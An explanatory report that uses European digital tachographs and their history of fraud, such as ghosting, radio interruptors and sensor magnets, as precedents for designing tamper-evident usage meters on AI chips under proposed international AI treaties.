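# Digital tachographs and odometer fraud as precedents for recording AI chip use

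## What would an AI chip's usage record have to prove, and why look at trucks and used cars?

Researchers who work on international agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed a usage meter, a device that records how much work a machine has done, for the specialised computer chips that run AI systems. Its record would have to prove to one state that another state did not use a chip, or used it only as agreed. No such meter is in service yet, so it is worth looking closely at two that are common on European roads. The tachograph, which European law has required in trucks for decades, records when a driver drives and rests. The odometer, which every car has, records the distance travelled. In both cases, the person who holds the vehicle also holds the meter and usually gains if it records too little, and both devices have a long history of fraud and of attempts to stop it.

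### A ten-day journey

Suppose a country has accepted limits on the computing power it puts into AI, and foreign inspectors watch its chips in a declared data centre. The owner ships a thousand of the chips to another declared data centre. They arrive ten days later, and the owner says they stayed in their crates the whole time. The foreign government wants proof that they were not running in a third building for part of that time.

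An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work of training a modern AI system (adjusting it on data until it performs well) or running one afterwards. No sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced processors, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes current ones by their large high-speed memory and dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices. The paper contains a full draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards AI that outperforms humans at everything. Scher and colleagues want chip use measured because nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before its training is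 over. Inspectors can, however, find out beforehand how many operations go into the training.

The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, FLOP for short) and put runs above 10²² under supervision. Sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre chips would reach 10²² in 7.3 days on the draft's assumptions of low-precision arithmetic at half of peak speed, so they would pass the lower threshold well within a ten-day journey if diverted. A thousand would perform about 8.6 × 10²³ operations in ten days, close to the upper limit. These estimates are high because they leave out the time needed to unpack, cable, power and cool the chips at a prepared site and then repack them. A somewhat larger shipment would make up for the lost time.

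Under the draft, a state must give fourteen days' notice of a transfer, an international technical body must approve it, and inspectors may observe. The body can also demand custody records. A meter adds little if an inspector stays with every crate for the whole journey. It matters when no inspector is with the chips, which could happen in an emergency, when the draft lets a state move chips first and report afterwards. The technical body must then verify that the transfer happened as reported.

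Other proposals have a similar need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them and found that four include on-chip verification and five include reporting of compute use. Aaron Scher co-wrote two of the eight, so the proposals are not all independent. Koopmanschap and Barten name transport as a point where a state could acquire chips outside an agreement, and they expect this to get easier as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

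### What a meter would count

In the verification literature, the prover holds the machine and must show how it ran, and the verifier reads the record and decides whether to believe it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses "prover" for a chip owner who cooperates with the authorities.

A meter could count hours under power, arithmetic operations or energy. Hours suit compute accounting, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes as a kind of bookkeeping. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks it by various means, and the owner then argues that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) remain unexplained for a violation to have occurred. A thousand chips on a ten-day journey would leave a gap of 240,000 chip-hours in the register.

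However, hours are a poor guide to how much computing took place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and how engineers set it up, and that external electrical measurements offer no simple way to infer the rate of computation. An hour count therefore gives only an upper limit on the computing done. A count of operations would be in the same unit as the treaty threshold, but it needs a trustworthy counter inside the chip. Energy is the easiest of the three to measure at a building, which already has an electricity meter, but that doesn't help here because the meter stays behind when the chips leave.

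The transit case is easier than the general one in that the owner claims the chips did nothing at all. A chip without power does no arithmetic, so the verifier would not have to convert hours into operations or tell permitted work from forbidden work. A small non-zero reading would still be normal, because a technician may switch the chips on at arrival to check that they survived. The parties would have to agree in advance on an allowance for this, in minutes rather than days. Any security circuit that runs on a battery during the journey must not register as use.

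### How mature on-chip meters are

Today's AI chips already record some of their own activity. The H100, for example, has performance counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power consumption. Engineers added these counters to find faults and tune software. The user can control and reset them directly, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report that grew out of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. A verifier who doesn't trust the user therefore can't rely on the counters as proof of how the chip was used.

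The most recent assessment, from April 2026, comes from Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, who sorted twenty mechanisms by readiness. On-chip metering landed in the class "requires R&D", which he reserves for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He distinguishes three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each of which holds a usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The weakness is that no single protective boundary surrounds them.
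- A separate "guarantee processor" that shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and watches all instructions and data going in and out. One enclosure is easier to harden, but it is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published what the extra step costs in speed.
- The existing performance counters, adapted for the purpose. This is the cheapest route and, in Ansari's judgement, the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat.

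His finding that no functional prototype exists rests on an earlier review by Barnett and colleagues, so it may lag behind unpublished work, but past forecasts give little reason for optimism. In July 2024 the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for guaranteeable chips of this kind, suggested that compelling prototypes could exist by the end of 2025, given a consolidated research effort. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards on-chip mechanisms. They estimate that a version able to withstand a state cheating in secret will take two to five more years. Ansari estimates that development will take 18 months to four years, and that it will take another four years before enough of the world's chips carry the result. Both ranges go back to the same 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

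### Five links between the machine and the verifier

Any usage record, on a truck or a chip, depends on five links, and a cheat needs to break only one of them. A sensor detects activity, a transmission path carries the signal, a store keeps the total, something ties the total to an identity, and the verifier reads the record.

On a chip, the sensor would be what O'Gara and colleagues call a secure meter. Like a performance counter, it counts quantities such as arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory, but the user cannot change its value, and it resets only on agreed occasions. The transmission path is just a short run of wires inside the package, and designers can easily forget it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that protecting each component separately is not enough, because someone may alter the data between them. A cryptographic module that receives a false number will process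 it without error and produce a false output.

A stored record can be rolled back, meaning returned to an earlier or lower value so that later use disappears. This is the classic fraud on car odometers. The remedy on a chip is a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down and keeps its value when the power goes off. Such a counter is hard to build for anything that counts as fast as an AI chip computes, because flash memory, the usual kind that survives a loss of power, is relatively slow to write and wears out if written too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps once an hour, and using a small capacitor that holds enough charge for one last save when the power fails. Without that last save, every interruption could erase up to an hour of work from the record.

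A tachograph identifies a truck's driver by a personal smart card, but the record of a chip in transit must first show that the chip that arrived is the one that left. It can do this with a digital signature, a code made with a secret key that shows who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own key pair, so that the secret key never exists anywhere else, and that a registry hold the public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The signature is reliable only if nobody extracts the secret key. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracts it from a chip that reports its own location can fake the location. The same person could sign a usage count of zero for a chip that was running elsewhere.

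The last step is reading the count. In the transit case, the verifier would take a signed count from the chip at departure and another at arrival, then subtract the first from the second. Each time, it would send a new random number for the chip to include in the signed answer. Otherwise someone could replay an old reading, which would still carry a valid signature. Nobody checks the chip during the ten days between readings, so the verifier relies entirely on the hardware having stayed intact.

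That explains why the physical casing gets so much attention in this literature. A tamper-resistant device is difficult to alter. A tamper-evident device may be easier to alter, but doing so leaves a visible or recorded trace. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard against states, by analogy with the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who do not need a lock that no government can break. Detecting tampering in transit is still difficult because intrusion sensors need electricity. O'Gara and colleagues discuss putting a battery inside the enclosure to cover shipping and storage. They also describe an enclosure whose tiny manufacturing irregularities serve as the source of the secret key. Opening it changes the irregularities, so the chip can no longer derive its key. This design needs no power in transit.

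### An old problem with a new machine

James Watt faced a version of this problem in the eighteenth century, as the security engineer Ross Anderson recounts in *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter of the 2020 edition of his textbook *Security Engineering*. Watt charged royalties on his steam engines according to how much they ran. A sealed counter recorded the revolutions, and his inspectors read it and billed the customer. The customer had the engine and the counter on his own premises, paid less if the counter ran slow, and saw an inspector only occasionally, though the engine at least stayed where Watt had installed it.

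Anderson's chapter sorts meters by who gains from which error. A taxi driver wants the meter to show too much, while a truck driver who works dangerously long hours wants the tachograph to miss some of them, and a seller who turns back an odometer wants a used car to look less worn than it is. Like the truck driver and the car seller, the owner of a smuggled or diverted AI chip wants the record to show too little use.

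He adds that the person being metered may prefer a meter that fails completely to one that gives false readings. One make of prepaid electricity meter in South Africa gave unlimited credit once its circuitry was destroyed, and customers found out. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sensibly counts a broken chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction. A similar rule for meters would treat a chip that arrives with a dead meter as having run for ten days.

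Writers on AI verification have mostly looked elsewhere for precedents. Scher and colleagues draw on arms control, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could weigh and in some cases X-ray vehicles leaving a missile plant. Ansari turns to the IAEA. These regimes are closer to the chip case than trucks and cars are in one very important way, because the suspected cheat is a government. But they mainly track objects and material, which are either present or missing. A chip, like a truck or a used car, can leave, work for a week and come back looking the same. One search of preprints and one of the wider web found no published work comparing tachographs or odometers with AI chips, so this report has no earlier version of the comparison to test its own against, though two searches could easily have missed one.

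## How does a digital tachograph record a driver's day?

Europe requires tachographs because it limits how long a truck driver may drive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006), still in force as amended, sets the daily and weekly limits. A driver may drive for nine hours a day, or ten on at most two days a week. The weekly maximum is 56 hours, which is four nine-hour days plus two ten-hour days. Drivers must take a break of at least 45 minutes after four and a half hours of driving, and may split it into 15 minutes and then 30. The European Labour Authority's *RT Driving and Resting* (2023), a leaflet for drivers, also gives a limit of 90 hours over two weeks, so a driver who uses the full 56 hours in one week has only 34 left for the next. Drivers must normally rest for at least 11 hours a day and 45 hours a week.

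The tachograph keeps a record for inspectors but does not stop drivers from breaking these limits. It warns them 15 minutes before they reach four and a half hours of continuous driving and again when they reach it.

### From paper charts to cards

Until the mid-2000s, tachographs recorded each day on a waxed paper disc that turned once in 24 hours while a stylus traced the truck's speed on it. The law set limits for a fortnight, but drivers had to carry only the discs for the current week and for the last driving day of the week before, so a roadside inspector couldn't add up two weeks. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2135/98* (1998) gives this as one reason for replacing paper with an electronic recorder and a personal card for each driver. Another reason was that commercial pressure had led some drivers to flout the rules.

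The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1360/2002* (2002) then set out the detailed design, and new vehicles had to have the digital device from May 2006. Ross Anderson, in *Monitoring and Metering*, gives August 2006 for the United Kingdom. Older trucks kept their paper instruments, so the two systems ran side by side for fourteen years by his count.

### From the gearbox to the vehicle unit

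A digital tachograph consists of a motion sensor, usually on the gearbox; a recorder in the cab, called the vehicle unit; and the cable between them. The current EU tachograph regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) keeps this division.

The sensor produces electrical pulses as the gearbox turns. A mechanic measures how many pulses it produces per kilometre and enters the figure into the vehicle unit. At 8,000 pulses per kilometre, a truck travelling at 80 km/h produces about 178 pulses a second. The vehicle unit divides the pulse count by the stored figure to get distance, and uses its own clock to get speed. The Commission allows errors of up to 4% on distance and 6 km/h on speed in everyday use.

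Driving time depends on a much cruder test. The vehicle unit treats the truck as moving when it has received more than one pulse a second for at least five seconds, which at 8,000 pulses per kilometre is a threshold of less than half a kilometre per hour. If the truck is driven at any point in a minute, the whole minute counts as driving time. An error in the pulses-per-kilometre figure therefore distorts recorded speed and distance but hardly affects recorded driving time.

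The vehicle unit switches to "driving" automatically when the truck moves and to "work" when it stops. Work includes loading, cleaning and paperwork, according to the European Union's *EU rules for working in road transport*. To record a break, the driver has to select "break/rest" by hand. If he does so within two minutes of stopping, the vehicle unit counts the break from the moment the truck stopped. The tachograph therefore measures driving but relies on the driver's selection for rest, so a driver who unloads pallets with the selector on "break/rest" is recorded as taking a lawful break.

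In earlier electronic tachographs, the sensor sent unencrypted pulses down a cable, and a device spliced into the cable could suppress them. In digital tachographs, the sensor encrypts its data and adds information that lets the vehicle unit check whether anyone has altered it. If the data stop or fail the check, the vehicle unit logs a "motion data error", recording when it started and ended and which card was in the slot.

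The vehicle unit then keeps using the sensor's unsecured data. The European Commission requires it to reject data from a card that fail the same kind of check. The rules probably differ because rejecting the sensor's data would leave a stretch of road with no record, which would suit a driver who wanted to hide it. The recording instead continues but is flagged, which makes the link tamper-evident.

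The vehicle unit's memory holds at least 365 days of activity changes, the odometer value at every midnight, and the time and odometer value whenever a driver inserts or withdraws a card. It also holds the truck's speed for every second of the last 24 hours in which it was moving. The memory must retain all of this for a year without external power, and when it is full, new entries replace the oldest. The unit records suspicious events in less detail. For power cuts, motion data errors and driving without a card, it keeps the longest event on each of the last ten days when one occurred, the five longest of the past year, and only a daily count of the rest.

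### Four kinds of card

Everyone who uses the vehicle unit identifies himself with a smart card, and the type of card determines what he can do.

| Card | May read | May change | Trace in the vehicle unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver card | The driver's own records; other drivers' names are blanked out | Activity while parked; activities other than driving for the time the card was out; country where the day starts and ends | Name, card number, time and odometer value at insertion and withdrawal |
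| Company card | Driver records, except for periods that another company has locked | A lock that keeps other companies out of its own period | The 20 most recent locks and the latest download |
| Workshop card | All records | Clock, odometer value, pulses per kilometre, tyre size, vehicle identity, paired sensor | Workshop, card number, old and new values |
| Control card (inspectors) | All records, including locked periods | None of the drivers' records | The 20 most recent inspections |

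The driver card stores at least 28 days of activity. Any card reader can read it, but only an authenticated vehicle unit can write activity data to it. The slot locks the card in place and releases it only when the truck is stationary and the data have been saved to the card. The card has little memory for political reasons. Anderson recounts in *Monitoring and Metering* that German officials wanted a plain memory device with room for detailed records, but the French insisted on a smart card after lobbying from their smart-card industry.

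A driver may hold only one valid card. The state where he lives issues it for up to five years, and if he loses it he may drive without one for 15 days. Workshop cards last at most a year and need a PIN, which locks after five wrong attempts. Member states may give them only to approved workshops. They may not give them to a business that could also hold a company card unless there is a good reason, so a haulier normally can't calibrate his own trucks.

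### Pairing the sensor with the vehicle unit

Encrypting the signal on the cable helps only if the sensor and the vehicle unit share a secret key, which someone has to install. Anderson, who reviewed the planned system for the British transport ministry in 1998, explains that a telephone hotline giving keys to garages would have failed because any key a mechanic could read out or write down would soon have been sold. Fitters had long conspired with truck drivers, and garage staff had abused similar helplines to get unlocking data for stolen cars.

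The vehicle unit is paired with its sensor by a method that engineers call "trust on first use" or the "resurrecting duckling". A duckling treats the first moving thing that it sees and hears as its mother. Similarly, a new vehicle unit accepts the first sensor that sends it a secret key, and after that accepts only that sensor. If the sensor breaks, a mechanic, who never sees the key, uses a workshop card to wipe it so that the vehicle unit can accept a new sensor.

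European Commission rules require a workshop card even for the first pairing of a sensor with a vehicle unit. A European authority generates two secret keys and combines them into a master key. Manufacturers build one of the two into every vehicle unit, and national authorities put the other on every workshop card. The vehicle unit needs the master key to read encrypted data inside the sensor, and it can assemble that key only while a workshop card is in its slot. The two secret keys are the same across Europe, so anyone who extracted one from a vehicle unit and the other from a workshop card would have the master key for every truck.

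After pairing, the vehicle unit checks the sensor's identity more than once an hour and whenever power returns. An unauthorised change of sensor produces a warning and a log entry. An authorised change leaves traces in several places:

- The sensor stores the date, time and vehicle unit of its first and its latest pairing.
- The vehicle unit stores the serial number of its current sensor and the date on which they were first paired. Its calibration log names the workshop and the card.
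- The workshop card stores at least 88 calibrations, each with the sensor's serial number, and a running total of all calibrations that anyone has made with the card.

A dishonest mechanic can still pair whatever he likes, but he has to do it under his own card number. This deters him only if the log is complete and somebody reads it, and the log has gaps. The vehicle unit keeps the first calibrations and the five most recent ones, and if there are several in one day it stores only the last. According to *Monitoring and Metering*, one model used the same code for a new sensor pairing and a power cut, so an inspector couldn't tell a re-pairing from a blown fuse.

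### The chain of keys

The cards and the vehicle unit identify each other without a shared secret. Each has its own private key for signing and a public key that others use to check its signatures. A device can trust another's public key only if a trusted authority has vouched for it, so the European Commission set up three levels. At the top, a European authority under the Commission's responsibility uses a single key pair to sign each member state's public key. Each member state then signs the public keys of the cards and vehicle units for which it is responsible. A signed public key, called a certificate, also states the type of device, so that a driver card cannot pass as a workshop card.

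When a driver inserts his card, the following happens:

1. The card and the vehicle unit exchange certificates.
2. Each uses the European public key to check the member state's signature key, and then uses that key to check the other device's certificate.
3. Each sends a fresh random number, which the other signs with its private key.
4. They agree on a temporary key that protects their messages until the driver withdraws the card, or for 240 messages, after which they need a new one.

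The same chain protects data that leave the truck. The vehicle unit signs every download, and an inspector in any country can check the file if he has the European public key from a source he trusts. Anderson reports that this worked less smoothly in court, where judges faced strings of hexadecimal digits on small paper printouts and had no approved equipment to verify them, so the police went back to copying a haulier's disk and sealing the copies in evidence bags.

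The chain is only as trustworthy as the bodies that run it, including the national authorities. Manufacturers, card issuers or authorities may generate a device's private key themselves and then insert it. The key therefore exists outside the device for a time, unlike the chip keys that O'Gara and colleagues propose.

### Seals, calibration and certification

Cryptography protects the data from the sensor onwards but cannot show that the sensor is still attached to the gearbox. In 2002 the European Commission listed unscrewing the sensor as a threat, to be countered with a seal. Workshops must seal every connection that, if opened, could let data be changed or lost without detection. Each workshop has its own mark, and national authorities keep a register of the marks. Anyone who breaks a seal, for instance to repair a speed limiter, must give the reasons in writing.

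An approved workshop inspects the whole installation at least every two years, and also after a repair, a change in tyre circumference or a new registration number, or if the clock is wrong by more than 20 minutes. The mechanic checks the seals, measures the tyres and recalibrates the device, typically by driving the unladen truck at about 50 km/h over at least a kilometre. The workshop then attaches a new plaque in the cab showing its name, the date, the tyre size and the pulses per kilometre.

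Sensors, vehicle units and cards also need a security certificate before they go on sale. The required level was E3 on a European scale that ran up to E6, and the Council insisted on tests by experts who knew the latest tampering techniques. A vehicle unit or sensor that can be opened must detect any opening of its case for at least six months without external power, a feature that would also be useful in chip enclosures.

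The certificate covers the equipment and is based on the assumption that people act as required. The Commission's security documents state as conditions that workshops enter the correct values, that inspectors check trucks regularly and at random, and that "Drivers must play by the rules and act responsibly".

### One nine-hour day

Suppose a driver inserts his card at 05:50 with 412,300 km on the odometer. The vehicle unit prompts him for his activities since he last withdrew the card, and he enters a night's rest. He checks the truck, drives from 06:00 to 10:30, takes a 45-minute break, drives from 11:15 to 15:45, does some paperwork and withdraws the card at 16:00. He has driven 630 km in nine hours, an average of 70 km/h, and the sensor has sent about five million pulses.

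| Place | What remains of the day | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle unit: activity | Each change between work, driving and rest, to the minute | At least 365 days |
| Vehicle unit: odometer | 412,300 km at insertion, 412,930 km at withdrawal and at midnight | At least 365 days |
| Vehicle unit: speed | 32,400 readings, one for each second of driving | The last 24 hours of driving |
| Driver card | The same changes of activity, the night's rest he entered by hand, 630 km for the day, the truck's registration number and odometer values | At least 28 days |
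| Haulier's computer | Signed copies of both, if the company downloads them | Depends on national rules and the company |

The speed readings disappear first. If the truck is driven for another nine hours on each of the next two days, the earliest readings can be overwritten on the afternoon of the third day.

An inspector who stops the truck a week later can compare the card with the vehicle unit, and the times and odometer values should match. He can also look for distance that no driver's card accounts for. If the odometer read 413,035 km at midnight, somebody drove another 105 km after the driver withdrew his card, which would take about an hour and a half at the same speed. The vehicle unit should have logged this as driving without a card, unless a second driver inserted his own. The inspector can also use the card to add up the driver's hours for the fortnight. If the driver had already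 driven 82 hours on the other days, this nine-hour day put him one hour over the 90-hour limit.

The match between card and vehicle unit is limited evidence that the record is correct, because both got their figures from the same sensor. If the sensor missed part of the journey, both would be wrong by the same amount. To detect this, the inspector needs a measurement of the journey that doesn't pass through the tachograph. With the first generation of digital tachographs, inspectors had to look for one outside the truck, in toll records, fuel receipts, delivery notes or, in Britain, a national network of cameras that read number plates. Suppose the tachograph's record puts the truck about 210 km into its route at 09:00. If a camera photographed it at that moment 300 km along the route, about 90 km are missing from both the card and the vehicle unit.

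## How did drivers and hauliers falsify tachograph records?

Ross Anderson had to find out how people cheated paper tachographs so he could advise the British transport ministry on whether digital ones would stop fraud. His paper *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (1998) takes its figures from a survey by the Vehicle Inspectorate, the agency that checked trucks on British roads. The survey covered 1,060 convictions for tachograph offences, 854 of them against drivers and 206 against operators, the companies that run the trucks. The 2020 edition of his textbook still uses the same survey.

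| Type of fraud | Drivers | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural: misuse of charts, names or the clock | 68% | 71% |
| Interference with the power supply, signal, cables or seals | 25% | 21% |
| Tampering with the instrument itself | 5% | 7% |
| Radio-controlled devices | 5 convictions | 1 conviction |

About 70% of the convictions involved no tampering with the equipment. In some of these frauds, drivers improvised by altering the clock to fake a rest, hiding the day's chart and inserting a fresh one, or drawing a trace by hand with compasses or a bottle top. Anderson thought that normally honest drivers did this when a delay forced them to choose between a late delivery and an unplanned break, and that an alert officer would probably notice.

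Other frauds took planning. A driver could pass off a hitch-hiker as his co-driver, or give as his starting point a village with such a common name that nobody could check the distance, such as La Hoya, a name shared by 17 villages in Spain. Hauliers often helped, and some had suspicious office fires when inspectors asked for the pay records and ferry tickets that would expose the fraud. Drivers were under considerable pressure to exceed their hours. In a union poll that Anderson cites, 40% of employed drivers said they had been asked to do so in the previous month.

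### Ghosting between Dundee and Southampton

Anderson's main example of procedural fraud is a company with depots in Dundee and Southampton that sends one truck each way every day. The journey is about 800 km and takes around ten hours, which a driver may do on only two days a week, so the company should employ four drivers. Each would drive half the route, sleep at the midpoint every other night and bring the other truck back the next day.

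The fraud needs only two drivers, one starting from Dundee and the other from Southampton. They meet at Penrith in the north of England, swap trucks, insert new charts and drive home. Penrith is nearer to Dundee, but suppose for simplicity that each leg takes five hours. Each man then drives ten hours a day and produces two charts, each showing five hours. If an inspector stops the Southampton driver on his way home on a Wednesday, the driver hands over only one chart for each day, so he appears to drive five hours a day.

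| Day | What he drove | Chart he shows | Chart he hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Southampton to Penrith and back, 10 hours | Penrith to Southampton, 5 hours | Southampton to Penrith |
| Tuesday | The same | Southampton to Penrith, 5 hours | Penrith to Southampton |
| Wednesday | The same, stopped on the way back | Penrith to Southampton | Southampton to Penrith |

The charts the driver shows are consistent with sleeping in Penrith on Sunday and Tuesday nights and driving five hours a day. Over two five-day weeks he would drive 100 hours, ten more than the law allows, but his charts would show only 50. This is called "ghosting" because the company has more drivers on paper than it employs.

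The instrument worked, the seals were intact, and the times and distances on every chart were correct. A more accurate or better protected sensor would not have helped, because the fraud lies in attributing the record to the wrong person. To expose it, an inspector would have to prove that the driver was in Southampton on a night when he claimed to be in Penrith, or compare the full set of charts from both trucks with the payroll. Anderson adds in *Monitoring and Metering* that ghosting is even harder to detect in mainland Europe, where a driver may work from depots in France, Belgium and the Netherlands on successive days.

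### Why electrical pulses made tampering easier

In the oldest tachographs, a rotating wire cable carried the motion of the gearbox to the instrument. A driver who tried to jam the mechanism was likely to strip its gear teeth or shear the cable, and would then have to explain the damage. Later paper tachographs used a gearbox sensor that sent electrical pulses down a wire, and a driver could interrupt those pulses without breaking anything. The speed trace dropped to zero, as if the truck had parked, and recovered when the pulses resumed.

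Drivers stopped the tachograph from recording speed and distance by unscrewing the sensor about two millimetres, shorting the cable, or replacing the tachograph's fuse with a blown one, which also gave them an excuse for the missing data. The missing distance figure might have helped inspectors expose other frauds.

According to Anderson, the change from mechanical to electronic instruments led to a tenfold rise in convictions for tampering with the supply. In the survey, tampering with the supply to electronic instruments accounted for 23% of driver convictions, compared with 2% for mechanical ones. He does not say how many trucks had each type, so part of the rise may reflect the spread of electronic instruments. But the physical explanation is convincing, and he reports that attempts to improve the electronic models mostly made the frauds more complex and harder to find.

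One attempt to prevent tampering was a wire-and-lead seal that would break if anyone unscrewed the sensor. Some fitters took bribes to wind the wire the wrong way round, so that it loosened instead of breaking. Workshops rather than individual fitters held the seals, which made it harder to prosecute anyone. One manufacturer put the truck's anti-lock brakes on the same fuse as the tachograph, so that a blown fuse would disable both, but many drivers still replaced the fuse with a blown one.

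European rules gave drivers another reason to interfere with the signal, because the truck's compulsory speed limiter also runs off the tachograph. A driver who only wanted to go faster therefore had to tamper with the record of his hours as well. In *Monitoring and Metering*, Anderson calls this a design error.

The most advanced device of the 1990s was the interruptor, a plastic cylinder that the fraudster spliced into the cable and the driver controlled from a radio key fob. The one Anderson pictured bore the label of a Japanese voltage regulator. The first press cut the recorded speed by 10%, the second by 20% and the third to zero, and the fourth restored normal operation. Only the zero setting hides driving time, because a truck recorded at 72 km/h instead of 80 is still recorded as moving. Miscalibration, the usual way of tampering with the instrument itself, doesn't hide driving time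 either. Corrupt fitters set the instrument to show about 90% of the true speed, which hides speeding and records an 800 km journey as 720 km but leaves the driver's recorded hours unchanged.

### What the convictions leave out

Only six of the 1,060 convictions involved radio-controlled devices, but British intelligence suggested that their use was becoming widespread. Police who stopped a speeding truck and couldn't find the device had trouble getting a conviction, because the sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted their radar. Officers usually discovered tampering through the paperwork, for example when a chart showed only 600 km for a journey from Dundee to Southampton. The survey therefore had a good chance of missing drivers who tampered but had plausible documents.

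Convictions therefore show which frauds the authorities could prove. They surely understate the use of interruptors, but the overall direction of the bias is less clear, because careful ghosting is also very hard to prove. The figures also come from Britain, which enforced the rules tightly. Industry sources told Anderson that in two member states almost nobody bought charts, presumably because many drivers there used none.

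Informed people in Britain thought that 5–10% of drivers were persistent offenders and that about half offended occasionally. The persistent offenders tended to work for certain operators, and when inspectors looked closely at those operators' vehicles, 20–40% showed signs of past tampering, such as faulty seals or suspiciously loose wiring. These vehicles were not a random sample, but six convictions are a poor guide to how many trucks carried such devices.

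### What Anderson predicted

The plan that Anderson reviewed was a set of prototypes called Tachosmart, which differed in some important ways from the system Europe adopted. He concluded that it would be "extremely vulnerable to the wholesale forgery of smartcards" and had "the potential" to cause a large-scale breakdown in control. When the British trade magazine Commercial Motor reported this in May 1998, it dropped the "potential" and said that the proposals would lead to both. He made seven more specific predictions:

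1. Ghosting would become easier while some trucks used charts and others used cards.
2. Criminals would copy the cards, especially those for workshops, and sell them through the same ferry terminals and transport cafés as interruptors.
3. Attacks on the gearbox sensor and its seal would continue.
4. Drivers would destroy their cards or make the equipment fail, in order to lose a record and fall back on weaker procedures.
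5. People with workshop cards would erase records from the vehicle unit.
6. Bogus vehicle units would appear that looked normal but had extra features for the driver or haulier.
7. Inspectors would lose the detail on paper charts that had helped them to spot fraud.

Looking back in 2007, he found it "simultaneously pleasing and depressing" that he had mostly been right. Because he was assessing his own work, a second account is useful. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) examined the same system four years after its introduction. The Commission also had a stake, since it had specified the system and wanted to revise the law.

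The long changeover from charts to cards tested the forecast about mixed fleets. If a company ran one truck of each kind, a ghosting driver could record five hours on a chart and five on his card. That way, he did not risk mixing up two charts for the same day when an inspector stopped him. Neither account gives a number of cases.

The Commission's figures don't support Anderson's view that some hauliers installed digital tachographs early because they were easier to cheat. He based this on about 20% of vehicles having them by 2008, somewhat more than he would have expected. The Commission counted about 400,000 new vehicles a year in a fleet of some six million, so normal replacement alone would have equipped 11% of the fleet by the beginning of 2008 and 18% by the end. After four years, it would have produced about 1.6 million vehicles with digital tachographs, and the manufacturers reported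 just over 1.5 million.

### False motion, correctly encrypted

The designers of the digital system foresaw most of the ways people would attack it. A security appendix added in 2002 to the European Union's *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3821/85* (1985) lists threats to the sensor and the vehicle unit. Users might manipulate the sensor's mechanical input, attack it with electromagnetic fields, use several identities or none, connect fake devices, change the clock, or exploit "organisational weaknesses" to run miscalibrated equipment.

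Encrypting the sensor's data made the interruptor in the cable less attractive, because altered data trigger a logged error. Fraudsters instead began to falsify the motion reading before the sensor encrypted it. *Cryptographic security mechanisms of the next generation digital tachograph system* (Colak, Bishop and colleagues, 2012), a report from the Commission's own research centre, describes how the sensor works. A toothed ring turning in the gearbox or inside the sensor causes small variations in a magnetic field. The sensor converts these into electrical signals, and a chip on its circuit board encrypts the data. A strong magnet nearby prevents the sensor from detecting the variations, so it sends the vehicle unit authentic, correctly encrypted data showing that a moving truck is standing still.

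Anderson's *Monitoring and Metering* describes a more elaborate device that simulates a gearbox. The driver moves the genuine sensor into a box of electromagnets and attaches a different sensor to the real gearbox. The box can reproduce the real motion, reduce it or leave it out, and the genuine sensor encrypts whatever it detects. This does the same job as the old interruptor, but one step earlier in the chain. The European Commission lists two further methods: altering the sensor's circuits, and inserting devices into the cable so that the tachograph records a lower speed or none.

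The use of magnets to falsify tachograph records became public knowledge in the Netherlands in 2008, after a union exposed it on television. *Dutch drivers use magnets to commit digitach fraud* (de Jong, 2008) reported that one of the union's members had faced dismissal for refusing to use a magnet. The union suggested that the fraud was common, but almost all the officials interviewed thought it was less widespread. It also seemed likely that some drivers used magnets just to move their trucks a hundred yards to unload without interrupting their recorded rest.

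Using a magnet could make the automatic gearbox on some trucks shift back to first gear, and a very strong magnet might disable the anti-lock brakes or apply the parking brake. Commercial Motor carried a similar warning from the British inspectorate in January 2009. Its *Tampering with evidence* (2010) shows that the warnings did not end the practice, as drivers who had once pulled a fuse now used magnets.

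Fraudsters also returned to remote control. Shaun McKeown, a forensic vehicle examiner for the British police, told the transport journalist Brian Tinham that they now operated their equipment by mobile phone or by switches hidden in key fobs. He advised workshops to look for physical signs that a truck had travelled farther than its records showed. If the tachograph has stopped recording, a major service due at 50,000 miles may not happen until the truck has travelled 75,000, and parts wear out sooner than expected from the odometer reading.

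A 2009 European Union directive told member states to check trucks for any device that alters data "prior to encryption". Its preamble describes manipulation devices as a "new threat" that followed the digital tachograph's introduction. The devices may have been new, but Anderson had pointed out in 1998 that the plan did nothing about the sensor's seal, and the 2002 appendix names both electromagnetic attack and unscrewing. The manufacturer Continental told Commercial Motor in January 2010 that it had built its tachograph to the European specification.

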